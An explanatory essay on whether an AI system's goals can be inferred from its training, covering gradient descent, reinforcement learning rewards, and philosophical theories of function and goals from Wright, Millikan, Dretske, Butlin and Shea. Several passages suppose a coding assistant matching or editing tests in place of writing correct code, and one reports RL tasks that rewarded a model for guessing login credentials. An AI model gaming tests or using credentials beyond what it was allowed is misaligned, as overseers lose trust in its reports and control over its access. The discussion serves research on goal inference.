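# Inferring an AI system's goals from how it was trained

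## Background on training, functions and goals

Inferring an AI system's goals from its training means working out what the system will steer towards by examining how it was trained, including the data, the objective, the order of the stages, and which versions its developers kept. A goal, or motivation, is whatever in a system steers its behaviour towards some outcome across different circumstances. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what it takes for a system to have a goal, and therefore about what its training can reveal.

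People try to infer an AI system's goals from its training because behaviour alone doesn't settle what they are. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give a medical example. An AI system chooses between treatments A and B, and has learned exactly how each one turns out in its usual patients. Suppose every patient now also takes a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two internal models of the disease fit all the earlier observations equally well but disagree about the new patients. Under one model, B succeeds in four out of five patients and A in one, while under the other, A succeeds in four and B in two. Someone who has only watched the system at work can't tell which model it uses, so they can't say which treatment it will choose.

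In that example the observer knows what the system is after, but with language models even this is uncertain. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that an animal's drives are fairly easy to guess (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most cases), so an observer can infer its beliefs from its actions. A language model's beliefs and drives are both unknown, and many combinations of them fit the same actions. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) identifies technical and conceptual problems both in behavioural tests for goals and in attempts to find goals in a model's internal states. The training history is another source of evidence, and developers can often record it in far more detail than biologists can recover the past of a species.

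### How developers produce a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large arrangement of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Current models have billions of weights. The model takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developers run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights so that its predictions improve. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, uses the context "I like my coffee with cream and ___". If the next word in the text is "sugar", a good model gives "sugar" a high probability. The loss measures how far the prediction fell short:

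loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability shrinks. The developers' software then computes the gradient, which for each weight is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

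new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

A toy model shows one update in full. It has a single weight, w, and only two candidates for the next word, "sugar" and "salt". Whenever the context contains a hot drink, the model gives "sugar" the probability 1/(1 + e^−w). Let w start at −1. The probability of "sugar" is then 0.27, and if "sugar" does come next, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. For this model the gradient works out at the probability minus 1, which is −0.73; it is negative because raising w would lower the loss. With a step size of 0.5:

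new w = −1 − 0.5 × (−0.73) = −0.63

The probability of "sugar" rises to 0.35 and the loss falls to 1.06. No term in the calculation represents a goal. A real run uses the same calculation to update billions of weights at once, based on the average loss over many tokens, and repeats the step many times.

*Olmo 3* (2025) documents the whole training sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and other text. A second stage used 100 billion tokens of higher-quality material, much of it mathematics and code, and a third used another 50 or 100 billion tokens that included many long documents. The second stage included instructions and worked reasoning, so the models were trained on assistant-like text well before the training intended to make them assistants.

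Post-training does that job. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data, and in supervised fine-tuning the data are example requests with good answers. The loss and the update rule stay the same as before. Olmo 3 then went through preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning.

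In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task. Software gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training updates the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, describes a generator that produces attempts and a trainer that computes weight updates from them. In one common version, the trainer compares each attempt with the average of its group. If the model tries a problem four times and succeeds once, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25. The successful attempt then counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25, and the update raises or lowers the probability of each attempt in proportion to these values. If all four attempts succeed, every difference is zero and the weights don't change. This is why the Olmo team discarded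 problems that the model already solved too often.

Rewards come from several sources. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a second model fitted to people's preferences produces the scores, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program produces them by matching an answer or running the code. Developers have since extended the second method to tasks that no program can check outright, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that they score these against written rubrics. Some preference methods use no reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a family of algorithms, including the one used for Olmo 3, that take gradient steps directly on the preference data.

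A reward is a number that scales an update to the model during training. The word suggests something that the model receives and might come to like, but the number need never appear in the model's input. We can't tell from this mechanism alone whether training on rewards produces a system that seeks reward.

Developers' choices also shape the result. For supervised fine-tuning of the larger Olmo 3 model, the team tried four step sizes in parallel and spent about twelve hours evaluating and merging the results. It had earlier merged two parallel runs into one model. A full training history therefore includes the starting weights, data, objective, update rule, order of training, and the developers' choices among versions.

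### Generalization and inductive bias

The toy update came from a sentence about coffee, but it also raised the probability of "sugar" after a sentence about tea, because the model uses the same weight w for every hot drink. If each drink had its own weight, the coffee sentence would not have changed the prediction for tea. Both designs fit the coffee sentence equally well, and they differ only on inputs that the data didn't include.

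Generalization is how a trained system behaves on inputs unlike those in its training. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. In the toy case, the bias comes from a visible design decision. In a large network, it arises from the architecture, the starting weights and the update rule together, and nobody can observe it directly. Fine-tuning starts from the weights produced by pretraining, so the earlier stages of training affect which solutions the later ones find.

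Knowing the training data is not enough to know the outcome of training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper calling for a science of how training produces behaviour, note that even broad findings can change with the random starting weights, and that data seen late in training has more influence than data seen early. They also distinguish two questions that researchers often confuse when they trace a behaviour to its source. The first is what would happen if the developers reshuffled the data and trained again. The second is how each example affected the model that a particular run produced. Someone who infers a goal from a model's training could be asking either question, and the answers can differ.

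### Objective, intention, function and goal

Developers might train a coding assistant by giving it thousands of programming tasks, running its code against tests for each one, and using the share of tests passed as the reward.

The training objective is the quantity that training updates increase or decrease, here the share of tests passed. During pretraining it was the loss on the next token, so a single model has several objectives over the course of training. The developers' intention is to get code that does what the user asked for. No formula captures that intention, so training uses the tests as a proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) represents the objective and the intention as separate functions, M for the measure used in training and G for how well a model satisfies the developer's intent. According to its analysis, M and G remain mismatched even when M is learned from human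 feedback.

Such mismatches happen in practice. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model, describes post-training that aimed at the values in the company's constitution, a public document about how it wants the model to behave. But some of the reinforcement learning tasks in which the model operated a computer unintentionally rewarded it for guessing login credentials, and related behaviour appeared in tasks held out from training. Anthropic removed the affected tasks from later runs.

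A function belongs to a part of a system. The coding assistant, for example, might contain a component that finds the expected values in a test file and carries them to where the model writes its code. Finding those values seems to be the component's function, as pumping is the heart's. Such claims are hard to settle. Trott discusses models that must distinguish the "lamb" in "marinated lamb" from the one in "friendly lamb". Disabling certain attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in a text, made the models worse at this. Trott still declines to conclude that these are "disambiguation heads", because deciding how broadly to describe a component's function is partly a philosophical problem. One well-known answer, the selected-effects theory, is that a thing's function is the effect for which selection favoured things of its kind.

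A goal, by contrast, belongs to the whole system. People whose hearts pump blood needn't care about blood, and an assistant with a component for finding expected values may or may not be out to match them. Three possible assistants show how much the objective can leave open:

| What steers the assistant | Tests thorough and correct | One test expects a wrong value | No tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
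| Doing what the user asked | Correct code | Correct code, and the test fails | Correct code |
| Passing the tests | Correct code | Code that returns the wrong value | Hard to say |
| Habits picked up from good programmers, with no overall goal | Correct code | Depends on which habit the file sets off | Mostly correct code |

If every training task had thorough and correct tests, all three assistants would receive the same reward, and the developers' logs would look the same whichever one training had produced. Inductive bias would then determine which one it produced. If some of the tests contained mistakes, the assistant that aims to pass the tests would receive more reward than the one that aims to do what the user asked, and the updates would tend to favour it, even though the developers intended to favour the other.

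The objective an AI system is trained on may not be the system's goal. Smith and colleagues doubt that a language model's drive is to "reduce training loss", though they consider it an obvious candidate. One could equally say that every animal's goal is to maximise its inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, the copies of its genes that it and its relatives pass on), yet nobody expects animals to think about that.

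### The constitutive and the evidential claim

A burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it. Identical damage from a lamp would be a different kind of burn. Smoking can cause lung cancer, but lung cancer isn't defined by its cause. A doctor who learns that a patient smoked for thirty years has reason to look for a tumour, but whether the patient has one is a fact about the present state of the lung.

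The constitutive claim is that a system's training history is part of what makes it true that the system has a given goal, just as a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. If so, two systems with identical weights could have different goals. The evidential claim is that training history is a clue to a system's goals, whatever makes it true that the system has them, just as a patient's history of smoking is a clue for a doctor making a diagnosis.

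Arguments for the constitutive claim often start with what a system's states represent and only later reach its goals. Their main source is teleosemantics, a group of theories on which content depends on functions acquired through selection or learning. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) explains that, on this view, an internal state that varies with something in the environment represents it only if the mechanism behind the state has the right kind of selectional history and the system uses the state in the right way. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies the idea to language models, holding that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss during training. This assumes that gradient descent is enough like selection, which is disputed. Other theories give training history a smaller role. *Propositional Interpretability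 in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes theories on which a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, and the conditions of training are only one candidate for those.

The claim that training is evidence about a system's goals does not depend on a theory of what gives goals their content. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to be able to forecast a model's properties from its training set-up, ideally before training begins. Researchers can already forecast the loss this way, but Biderman and colleagues regard forecasting capabilities, biases and safety-relevant behaviour as the hard part that remains. Such forecasts could be right or wrong whatever a goal turns out to be.

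Someone can accept either claim without the other. For example, a person who thinks that a system's goals consist entirely in its present organisation can accept only the evidential claim and use the system's past to guess at that organisation, as the doctor does with the lung.

Someone can also accept only the constitutive claim, because nobody knows a system's full training history and the known part may fit several goals. This position sounds stranger, since if history makes the goal what it is, knowing the full history should reveal the goal. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) recounts an objection by the philosopher Jerry Fodor to explaining content by function. If all and only flies are small, dark flying things, then a mechanism for catching flies and a mechanism for catching small, dark flying things have the same record of success. The same problem arises for the coding assistant if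 every correct program passes its tests and every faulty one fails. A defender of the constitutive claim can insist that training selected for either correct code or passed tests, but not both, and still admit that nobody can tell which from the training logs.

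## The view that selection history gives a thing its function and its goal

The constitutive claim draws on a theory of function that philosophers first worked out for organs. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. It does both with every beat, yet biologists hold that hearts are for pumping and that the thump is a side effect. Larry Wright, in a 1973 article that Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits with reorienting the debate, explained the difference by asking why hearts are there at all. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports the proposal, the function of X is Z if and only if:

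- Z results from X's being there, and
- X is there because it results in Z.

Nobody has a heart because hearts thump, so thumping fails the second condition. But the formula wrongly implies that pumping is not the function of a heart too diseased to pump, since such a heart doesn't result in pumping. The second condition is also too broad. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go, he is still holding on because holding on lets the current through. By Wright's formula, the function of his grip is then to let the current through. Wright later conceded the case and required the result to be a "virtue", which for evolved traits means an adaptive one.

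Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, avoids both faults by moving the performance into the past and naming the process that made it matter. Split into its parts, Neander's definition is that a trait X of an organism O has the function of doing F if and only if:

1. traits of X's type did F in O's ancestors,
2. doing F contributed to those ancestors' inclusive fitness, and
3. this caused natural selection to favour the genotype that produces X.

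Pumping meets all three conditions, but thumping meets only the first, because hearts kept our ancestors alive by pumping and would have done so just as well in silence. Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, mentions a difficult case in which a doctor hears something wrong in a heartbeat and saves the patient, so the heart is still there partly because of its sound. Neander's third condition handles this case, since one rescue doesn't explain why the genes for hearts spread.

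*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) gives a broader definition that isn't restricted to genes. Roughly, an item has F as its "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists because they did F. This definition covers words, customs and screwdrivers as well as kidneys. Millikan denies any overlap with Wright, who explicitly refused to read "because X does Z" as "because things like X have done Z in the past".

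### What the history explains

A selected-effects theorist can distinguish functions from accidental benefits. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, points out that adrenalin speeds up the metabolism and so helps overweight people to lose harmful fat, but nobody thinks that this is adrenalin's function. The selected-effects explanation is that weight loss was not the reason our ancestors' bodies came to secrete adrenalin.

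The theory also solves a puzzle about time. People often say that we have kidneys to filter the blood, but a kidney has to exist before it can filter anything, so its filtering seems to come too late to explain why it exists. Garson explains that the statement makes sense if it refers to earlier kidneys, which filtered blood and so helped their owners survive and have offspring that grew kidneys too.

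Millikan argues mostly from malfunction. A heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because it descends from hearts that pumped and exists because they did. If function depended only on what a thing can do now, a heart that lost the ability to pump would also lose the function, so its failure to pump wouldn't be a malfunction. Similarly, a can opener too badly made to open a can is still a can opener. The fact that typical can openers work doesn't explain why the broken one belongs with them, and typical members of a kind can fail too, as most mating displays may attract no mate. Resemblance isn't enough either, since a piece of driftwood can look exactly like an oar.

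Millikan extends the point to behaviour. We identify behaviours such as fleeing and stalking by their purpose, and an animal that gets caught was still fleeing. Some theories of purpose start from successful behaviour and then loosen the definition to include failures. They need a threshold for how strong the tendency to succeed must be, and Millikan thinks any threshold would be arbitrary.

William Harvey discovered the heart's function two centuries before Darwin, which is an obvious objection to defining function by selection history. Millikan replies that her definition is theoretical, like the definition of water as H₂O, and people could recognise water without knowing any chemistry. Neander instead analyses the concept of function that biologists use. Millikan adds that in the actual world a complicated, well-adapted structure is an infallible sign of the right sort of history, much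 as red litmus paper is a sign of acid. So Harvey could infer the heart's function by examining the organ, even though the function consists in its history. Millikan accepts that, on her definition, an exact double of a person, formed by pure accident, would have a heart-like organ with no function.

An emu's wings descend from wings that flew, but they are no longer for flying, so some versions of the theory count only recent selection. Applying these versions to a language model that has gone through pretraining and several rounds of post-training would also require deciding how recent the training must be to count.

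### From functions to what a state represents

Toads snap at small, dark, moving things, and so does the frog in many versions of this much-discussed case. On Millikan's account of mental content, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, we can work out what the toad's visual state represents in four steps:

1. The toad has a prey-catching system whose function is to feed it, because earlier systems of that kind fed earlier toads and were passed on as a result.
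2. The system acts on a state that the toad's visual system produces. Millikan calls the system that uses the state its "consumer".
3. On the past occasions when acting on this state got a toad fed, there was food where the tongue landed. The presence of food is therefore what Millikan calls a Normal condition, one under which the system historically performed its function.
4. The state represents that there is food there.

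If an experimenter rolls a pellet past, the toad goes into the same state and snaps. No food is there, so the state is false. A cruder theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it, can't allow for this mistake. Both flies and pellets cause the state, so on that theory the state would mean "fly or pellet", and the toad would be right every time.

The animal that uses a signal determines its content, even when a different animal sends it. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016) gives the example of monkeys' alarm calls, where the behaviour of the monkeys that hear the call determines when it is true. The signal doesn't have to be reliable. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, the others dive. The slap can mean danger even if most slaps are false alarms, provided that diving has saved enough beavers.

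Not all selected-effects theorists accept that the toad represents food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Neander and Peter Schulte that, in mainstream theories of vision, the brain represents visible features first and hidden ones, such as being nutritious, only afterwards. They think Millikan's approach goes straight to the hidden benefit and so gives the wrong contents for the science of perception. Two people who agree about the toad's entire evolutionary past, and agree that it determines the content, can therefore still disagree about what the content is.

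### Desires

Papineau's account of the mind first explains what desires are for, then uses this to explain the contents of beliefs. A desire is for the effect that led past selection to favour that desire, or the ability to form it. A desire for food is for food because it moved our ancestors to get food, and selection favoured it for doing so. A belief's content is what has to be true for the action based on it to succeed. If someone who wants food goes to the fridge, the belief behind the trip is that there is food in the fridge. The desire is still for food even if the fridge is empty, just as a failing heart is still for pumping. Millikan reaches a similar result for conscious intentions, whose proper functions match what the person intends.

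Every trait that natural selection favoured helped its owners leave descendants, but that doesn't make every desire a desire for offspring. In Neander's definition, a trait's function is what it did that contributed to fitness, not the contribution itself. Hearts contributed by pumping and kidneys by filtering. In the same way, hunger contributed by getting animals to eat and thirst by getting them to drink. If both were desires for offspring, the difference between them couldn't explain why one animal goes to the carcass and another to the river. An organism can still want offspring, but only if it has a desire that selection favoured for getting organisms to produce them.

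This view has difficulty saying which effect in a chain is the goal. Eating provided nourishment, which aided survival, which led to descendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone who wants sex but not babies or bonding, although those may be what made the desire useful. A defender could pick the earliest effect specific to the desire, which correctly gives "sex". But for the toad, the same rule gives "catch the small dark thing", whereas Millikan wanted the answer to be "food".

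Paul Pietroski invented some creatures, the kimu, to raise a related worry. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them an inner state that responds to red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. The mutation spreads only because the climbers are away from the valley at dawn, when predators called snorf hunt there. The kimu seem to want to see red, but on Millikan's theory the state represents freedom from snorf, and Millikan accepts this. Carolyn Price defends this result by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. But Pietroski says that if someone plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will eagerly walk over to it. Even someone who agrees with Millikan about what the kimu want would predict their movements better by thinking about red.

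Inferring that a system wants reward because it was trained on reward is the same mistake as inferring a universal desire for offspring from natural selection. If gradient descent counts as selection, reward plays the role that fitness plays in Neander's definition. It explains why training strengthened a disposition, and the disposition's function is whatever it did to earn the reward. Suppose a coding assistant tends to check that its loops stop at the right point and to copy expected values out of the test file, and that training strengthened both tendencies because the resulting code passed its tests. The first tendency is for getting loops right and the second is for matching the tests, so neither is for reward.

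A selected-effects theorist could still conclude that a model's goal is reward. Suppose training produced a state that leads the model to work out how the current task is scored and do whatever scores well, whether that means writing correct code or editing the tests. If training strengthened this state because it led to high scores on many kinds of tasks, then its function is to produce high scores.

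Some desires lack the selection history this view requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a person who wants to dance around a magnolia tree wearing carrots for horns, which probably nobody has wanted before. Other desires, such as wanting rain tomorrow, can't do anything to bring about what is wanted. The usual answer is that the concepts in a new desire get their contents from older uses and combine as words do in a new sentence. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, argues that Millikan's theory can already handle novelty. For example, the mechanism that changes a chameleon's colour has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on, so when it sits on a pattern no chameleon has ever met, its new colouring is for matching that pattern.

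### Artefacts

Garson observes that windscreen wipers are on cars because they clear water, so they seem to fit Wright's formula. But the first wiper was there because someone expected it to work, not because earlier wipers had worked. Cummins concludes more generally that a part's presence in an artefact is explained at most by the designer's belief about what it will do, never by what it actually does. On that view, artefacts get their functions from their makers' intentions, and a theory built on selection doesn't cover them.

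Some philosophers have tried to account for selection and design together. Around 1900, the French philosopher Edmond Goblot held that functions are selected effects, and according to Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot's (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, he counted intelligent design as a kind of selection. Millikan instead adds a second clause to her definition of proper function. The original clause covers most screwdrivers, which are copies of earlier screwdrivers that people kept copying because they turned screws. The second clause covers things without working ancestors. If a device has the function of bringing about F, and normally does so by producing something, then its product has F as a *derived* proper function. An inventor's intention to get cans open is such a device, so the gadget that results from it is for opening cans, even if it uses an entirely new principle,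 looks like no earlier can opener and never opens a can.

*Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective* is more sceptical. It argues that selection doesn't pick out proper functions correctly and that fitness has no counterpart in culture, and it recommends studying how people reproduce and use things. The function suggested by an object's history of copying can differ from the one its makers intend. Pipe cleaners, for example, began as tools for smokers, but manufacturers now make many of them for children's crafts.

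A coding assistant might have functions of both kinds. Its developers want correct code, so by Millikan's added clause its function is to produce correct code, however badly it does so. If training is selection, some of its parts may also have the function of passing tests, and these functions conflict when the tests are wrong. But the function the assistant gets from its developers is not evidence that it wants to write correct code, since a can opener also has a function and wants nothing.

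### Cummins's alternative

Cummins thinks scientists talk about functions for another purpose, to explain how a whole system does something complicated. On an assembly line, each worker's function is whatever we have to mention to explain how the line turns out its product. On Cummins's definition, a part x has the function of doing F in a system s, relative to an analysis of how s can do G, if and only if x can do F in s and the analysis adequately explains s's ability to do G partly by x's ability to do F. Hearts have the function of pumping relative to an account of how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste around the body, whatever their history.

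One objection is that this account makes thumping a function of the heart, because thumping helps to explain how the circulatory system makes a throbbing noise. Cummins replies that an analysis is worth giving to the extent that the parts' abilities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and that how the parts are organised explains much of what the whole does. Explaining a noise by smaller noises does badly on all three counts. Cummins admits that this makes talk of functions a matter of degree.

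Cummins also attacks the idea that a function explains why a trait is there. Freshwater protozoans have a contractile vacuole, a small sac that expels excess water. Marine protozoans have the vacuole too, although their problem is too little water. Cummins argues that an organism has a structure because its genes specify it, whatever the structure does, and that selection can weed out bad genetic plans but can't rewrite them. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* answers that functions can help to explain why structures are present, even in evolved organisms. For example, when selection makes a genetic plan common, there are many more copies of it in which later mutations can occur, so what early hearts did affects whether complicated hearts ever appear.

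Many philosophers now think that the two theories answer different questions. Millikan grants that clouds function as rain-makers in the water cycle, but says that in another sense they have no function, because they have no purpose. Cummins explicitly sets purposes aside. Allen and Bekoff, in *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior*, accept both notions in biology. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, resists a neat division between the two, arguing that physiologists also need a notion of normal function to explain how bodies work, and that Cummins's original definition doesn't supply it.

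The difference affects what an experiment on a neural network can show. Trott's "lamb" experiment is evidence that the attention heads have a function in Cummins's sense, but it doesn't show that training strengthened them for that job. Suppose the coding assistant has a component for finding expected values. If a user gives the assistant a task with no tests, the component may contribute nothing to the answer. It then has no function, in Cummins's sense, in an explanation of how the assistant produced that answer. On the selected-effects theory, the component is still for matching tests if training built it for that.

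## The view that learning gives a trained network its contents and goals

Selected-effects theorists began with organs, which evolved over many generations. Training instead changes a single network repeatedly, which looks more like an animal learning than a species evolving. The American philosopher Fred Dretske based a theory of the mind on this kind of learning, most fully in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), and several philosophers have since adapted it or related theories to artificial networks.

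### Dretske's account of learned behaviour

Dretske wanted to explain how a thought can cause behaviour because of what the thought is about. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the theory as three conditions. An output of type B is an action if an internal state of type R causes it, and:

1. R-states correlate with some feature E of the environment,
2. the system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state, and
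3. it learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

Suppose a bird pecks at whatever it comes across, and its visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view. Red pellets taste good, so the bird learns to peck when it is in that state. Before the learning, the state only carried information about red pellets, as smoke carries information about fire. Afterwards the bird uses the state as an indicator, and Dretske holds that the state now represents red pellets, or even that the bird believes they are there.

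The third condition links this content to the behaviour. If the state had not correlated with red pellets, pecking in that state would not have brought the bird food, and the connection would not have formed. So the bird pecks partly because the state indicates red pellets. The theory also allows for mistakes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains that Dretske ties a state's content to the information it carried while the animal was learning, so a bird that later pecks at a red bead has mistaken it for a pellet.

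Daniel Dennett objected that Dretske gives no good reason why learning, rather than evolution or design, has to set up the connection. One answer is that otherwise thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying by itself, and adds that an agent may need some independence from the information its designers or genes gave it. Dretske thought the learning requirement ruled out genuine artificial intelligence, because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. This conclusion is strange now, and Butlin notes that it was surprising even then, since *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in neural networks.

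### Butlin on which networks have goals

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. In each training step, it assigned probabilities to the categories, the software compared these with the correct label, and gradient descent adjusted the weights. After enough training, some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas, and it causes the output "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three of Dretske's conditions, but it isn't pursuing anything. It has the function of classifying images, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood.

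Butlin concludes that Dretske's conditions are too weak for agency, and traces the problem to how AlexNet learned. In supervised learning, the feedback specifies the correct output for each input, and the outputs don't affect later inputs. If AlexNet mistakes a panda for a bear, it still receives the same next picture. A reinforcement learner's only feedback is a reward, and its outputs help determine its next input. DQN, which learned to play Atari games from the screen's pixels and the score, often had to make moves that earned no points at the time but led to positions where it could score.

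DQN works with estimates written Q(s, a), which stand for the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move, the learning algorithm adjusts the estimate for that move in the direction of the temporal-difference error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward from the move. Q(s′, a′) is the current estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less. The first two terms add up to a new estimate of the move's value, and the error is the difference between this and the old estimate.

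Suppose a game starts in a hall containing a coin and a key. Taking the coin scores 1 point and ends the game. Taking the key scores nothing but leads to a room with a locked door, and opening the door scores 10 points and ends the game. Let every estimate start at zero, let γ be 0.9, and let each update move the estimate by half of the error. While exploring, the system happens to take the key in its first three games:

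| Game | Error for taking the key | New estimate for the key | Error for opening the door | New estimate for the door |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 2.25 | 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 + 0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25 = 4.5 | 4.5 | 10 + 0 − 7.5 = 2.5 | 8.75 |

The estimate for the key stays at 0 in the first game, because the estimate for the door was still 0 when the system took the key. In the second game, the estimate for the key starts to rise because the estimate for the door has risen. The estimate for the coin can never rise above 1, so after two games the key already has the higher estimate, although taking it has never scored a point. If γ were 0, the estimate for the key would stay at 0 and the system would settle on the coin.

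Butlin calls behaviour of this kind instrumental, and proposes that an entity is an agent if and only if:

- learning is part of why it produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, and
- that learning was sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it drew on information about how outputs affect later inputs, and worked to promote some form of feedback over whole episodes.

Butlin also intends this as an account of having goals. A part of a system gets a function when feedback preserves it because of its effects. But the whole system gets a goal only if its learning was sensitive to the effects of its outputs.

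The definition covers learners that work differently from DQN. Some build a model of their environment and search ahead in it, and *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) argues that these may even act for reasons. Others just average the reward that followed each choice. A robot programmed to get through one particular maze doesn't qualify, because it learned nothing. A system that learns which of several slot machines pays best doesn't qualify either, because pulling a lever leaves it facing the same machines as before.

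Imitation is a more awkward case. Suppose someone uses supervised learning to train a second network to copy the trained player's choices in the key game. Both networks take the key and open the door. Butlin holds that only the original is an agent, because the copy's training was not sensitive to what taking a key leads to. This is a version of the constitutive claim, since it implies that two systems can behave identically but differ in whether they have goals. Butlin accepts it because a theory based on what happens at the moment of choice can't easily separate AlexNet from DQN, as neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. That may be right, but learning that the copy has no goal doesn't help someone who only wants to predict what it will do.

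The goals Butlin attributes to a system can also differ from what steers its behaviour. Suppose the developers stop all further learning in the original player and then change the game, so that the door scores nothing and the coin scores 10. Butlin counts systems that have stopped learning as agents, so the player still has its goal, and it will go on taking the key. On Butlin's account it now seems to be failing at that goal, because the goal is a standard of success and the standard is reward. But reward clearly isn't steering the player, or it would take the coin. Butlin says the account isn't meant to capture the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour in animals, or what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. We can use the account to work out which systems can succeed or fail as wholes, but not what such a system would do if the rewards changed.

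### Where language models fall

Pretraining resembles AlexNet's training. The feedback is the token that actually came next, and the model's predictions don't affect which text it receives afterwards. Butlin therefore denies that a model with only this training is an agent. Butlin thinks people easily miss this because of how they use such models. When a model writes a paragraph, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so planning ahead would be useful, but its training didn't reward planning.

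Butlin mentions that developers had begun to fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning, but doesn't say whether this makes them agents. The answer depends partly on what counts as one output. If a model writes an answer and receives a reward for it, we could treat the whole answer as one output. The model is then like the system with the slot machines, which isn't an agent. We could also treat each token as an output. Each token changes the input for the next one, and the reward at the end strengthens early tokens partly for what they led to, much as in the methods that average the rewards following each choice. It's uncomfortable that whether the model is an agent depends on which description we choose, since the training is the same on both.

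Longer tasks give a clearer case. Suppose the coding assistant runs its program, reads an error message, edits a file and runs the program again, and only then receives a reward based on the tests. Running the program early brings no reward itself, but it produces an error message that the assistant can use, like the key that leads to the door. If training strengthened the habit of running the program early because the error message is useful, the case meets Butlin's conditions.

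Even then, not everything the assistant does would be an action. Butlin thinks reinforcement learners become agents gradually, as this kind of learning comes to explain more of their outputs. The assistant's grammar probably comes almost entirely from pretraining, but its habit of running programs early may come from reinforcement learning. If developers fine-tune a second model on transcripts of the assistant's work, that model is a copy like the one in the key game. On Butlin's account it has no goals, however well it fixes programs.

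### Task functions and what the states of a language model represent

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) offers a broader theory that doesn't require learning. Its central notion is a task function. Roughly, an outcome is a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly, across a range of circumstances, and if some process stabilised the system's disposition to produce it because of that outcome. Shea allows three such processes:

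- natural selection, as when frogs that caught food left more descendants,
- the survival of an individual, as when catching food keeps one frog and its habits going, and
- learning from feedback, as when the bird's reward strengthens its pecking.

Shea limits the list because not everything that persists through its effects has a function, as with the man gripping the electrified pole. Shea treats selection and learning differently because they are how complex systems in nature come to achieve outcomes reliably, often by using representations.

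AlexNet has a task function in this sense, because feedback stabilised its disposition to label pictures correctly and it also does this for new pictures. But it has no goal in Butlin's sense, so a task function is not enough for one. A task function still provides a standard of success for the whole system, and Shea uses such standards to work out what the system's internal states represent.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, draws on theories of this family to ask whether the states of a model trained only on text can be about anything outside text. It gives two conditions for this. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. A state can meet the first condition indirectly, because the training text was written by people who have encountered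 things like dogs and rainstorms. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, most of us also know about quarks and ancient cities only through books, diagrams and other people, though a language model depends on such sources for everything.

Their main argument for the second condition is about fine-tuning. Developers fine-tune chatbots to be accurate as well as helpful and harmless. Whether an answer about Poland is accurate depends on Poland, so if a state survives this training because it helps the model answer accurately, it survives because of the information it carries about Poland. One can say that the model's proximate function is still to predict or produce the next token, since that is all it ever does, and that its ultimate function is to give accurate and helpful answers by producing those tokens.

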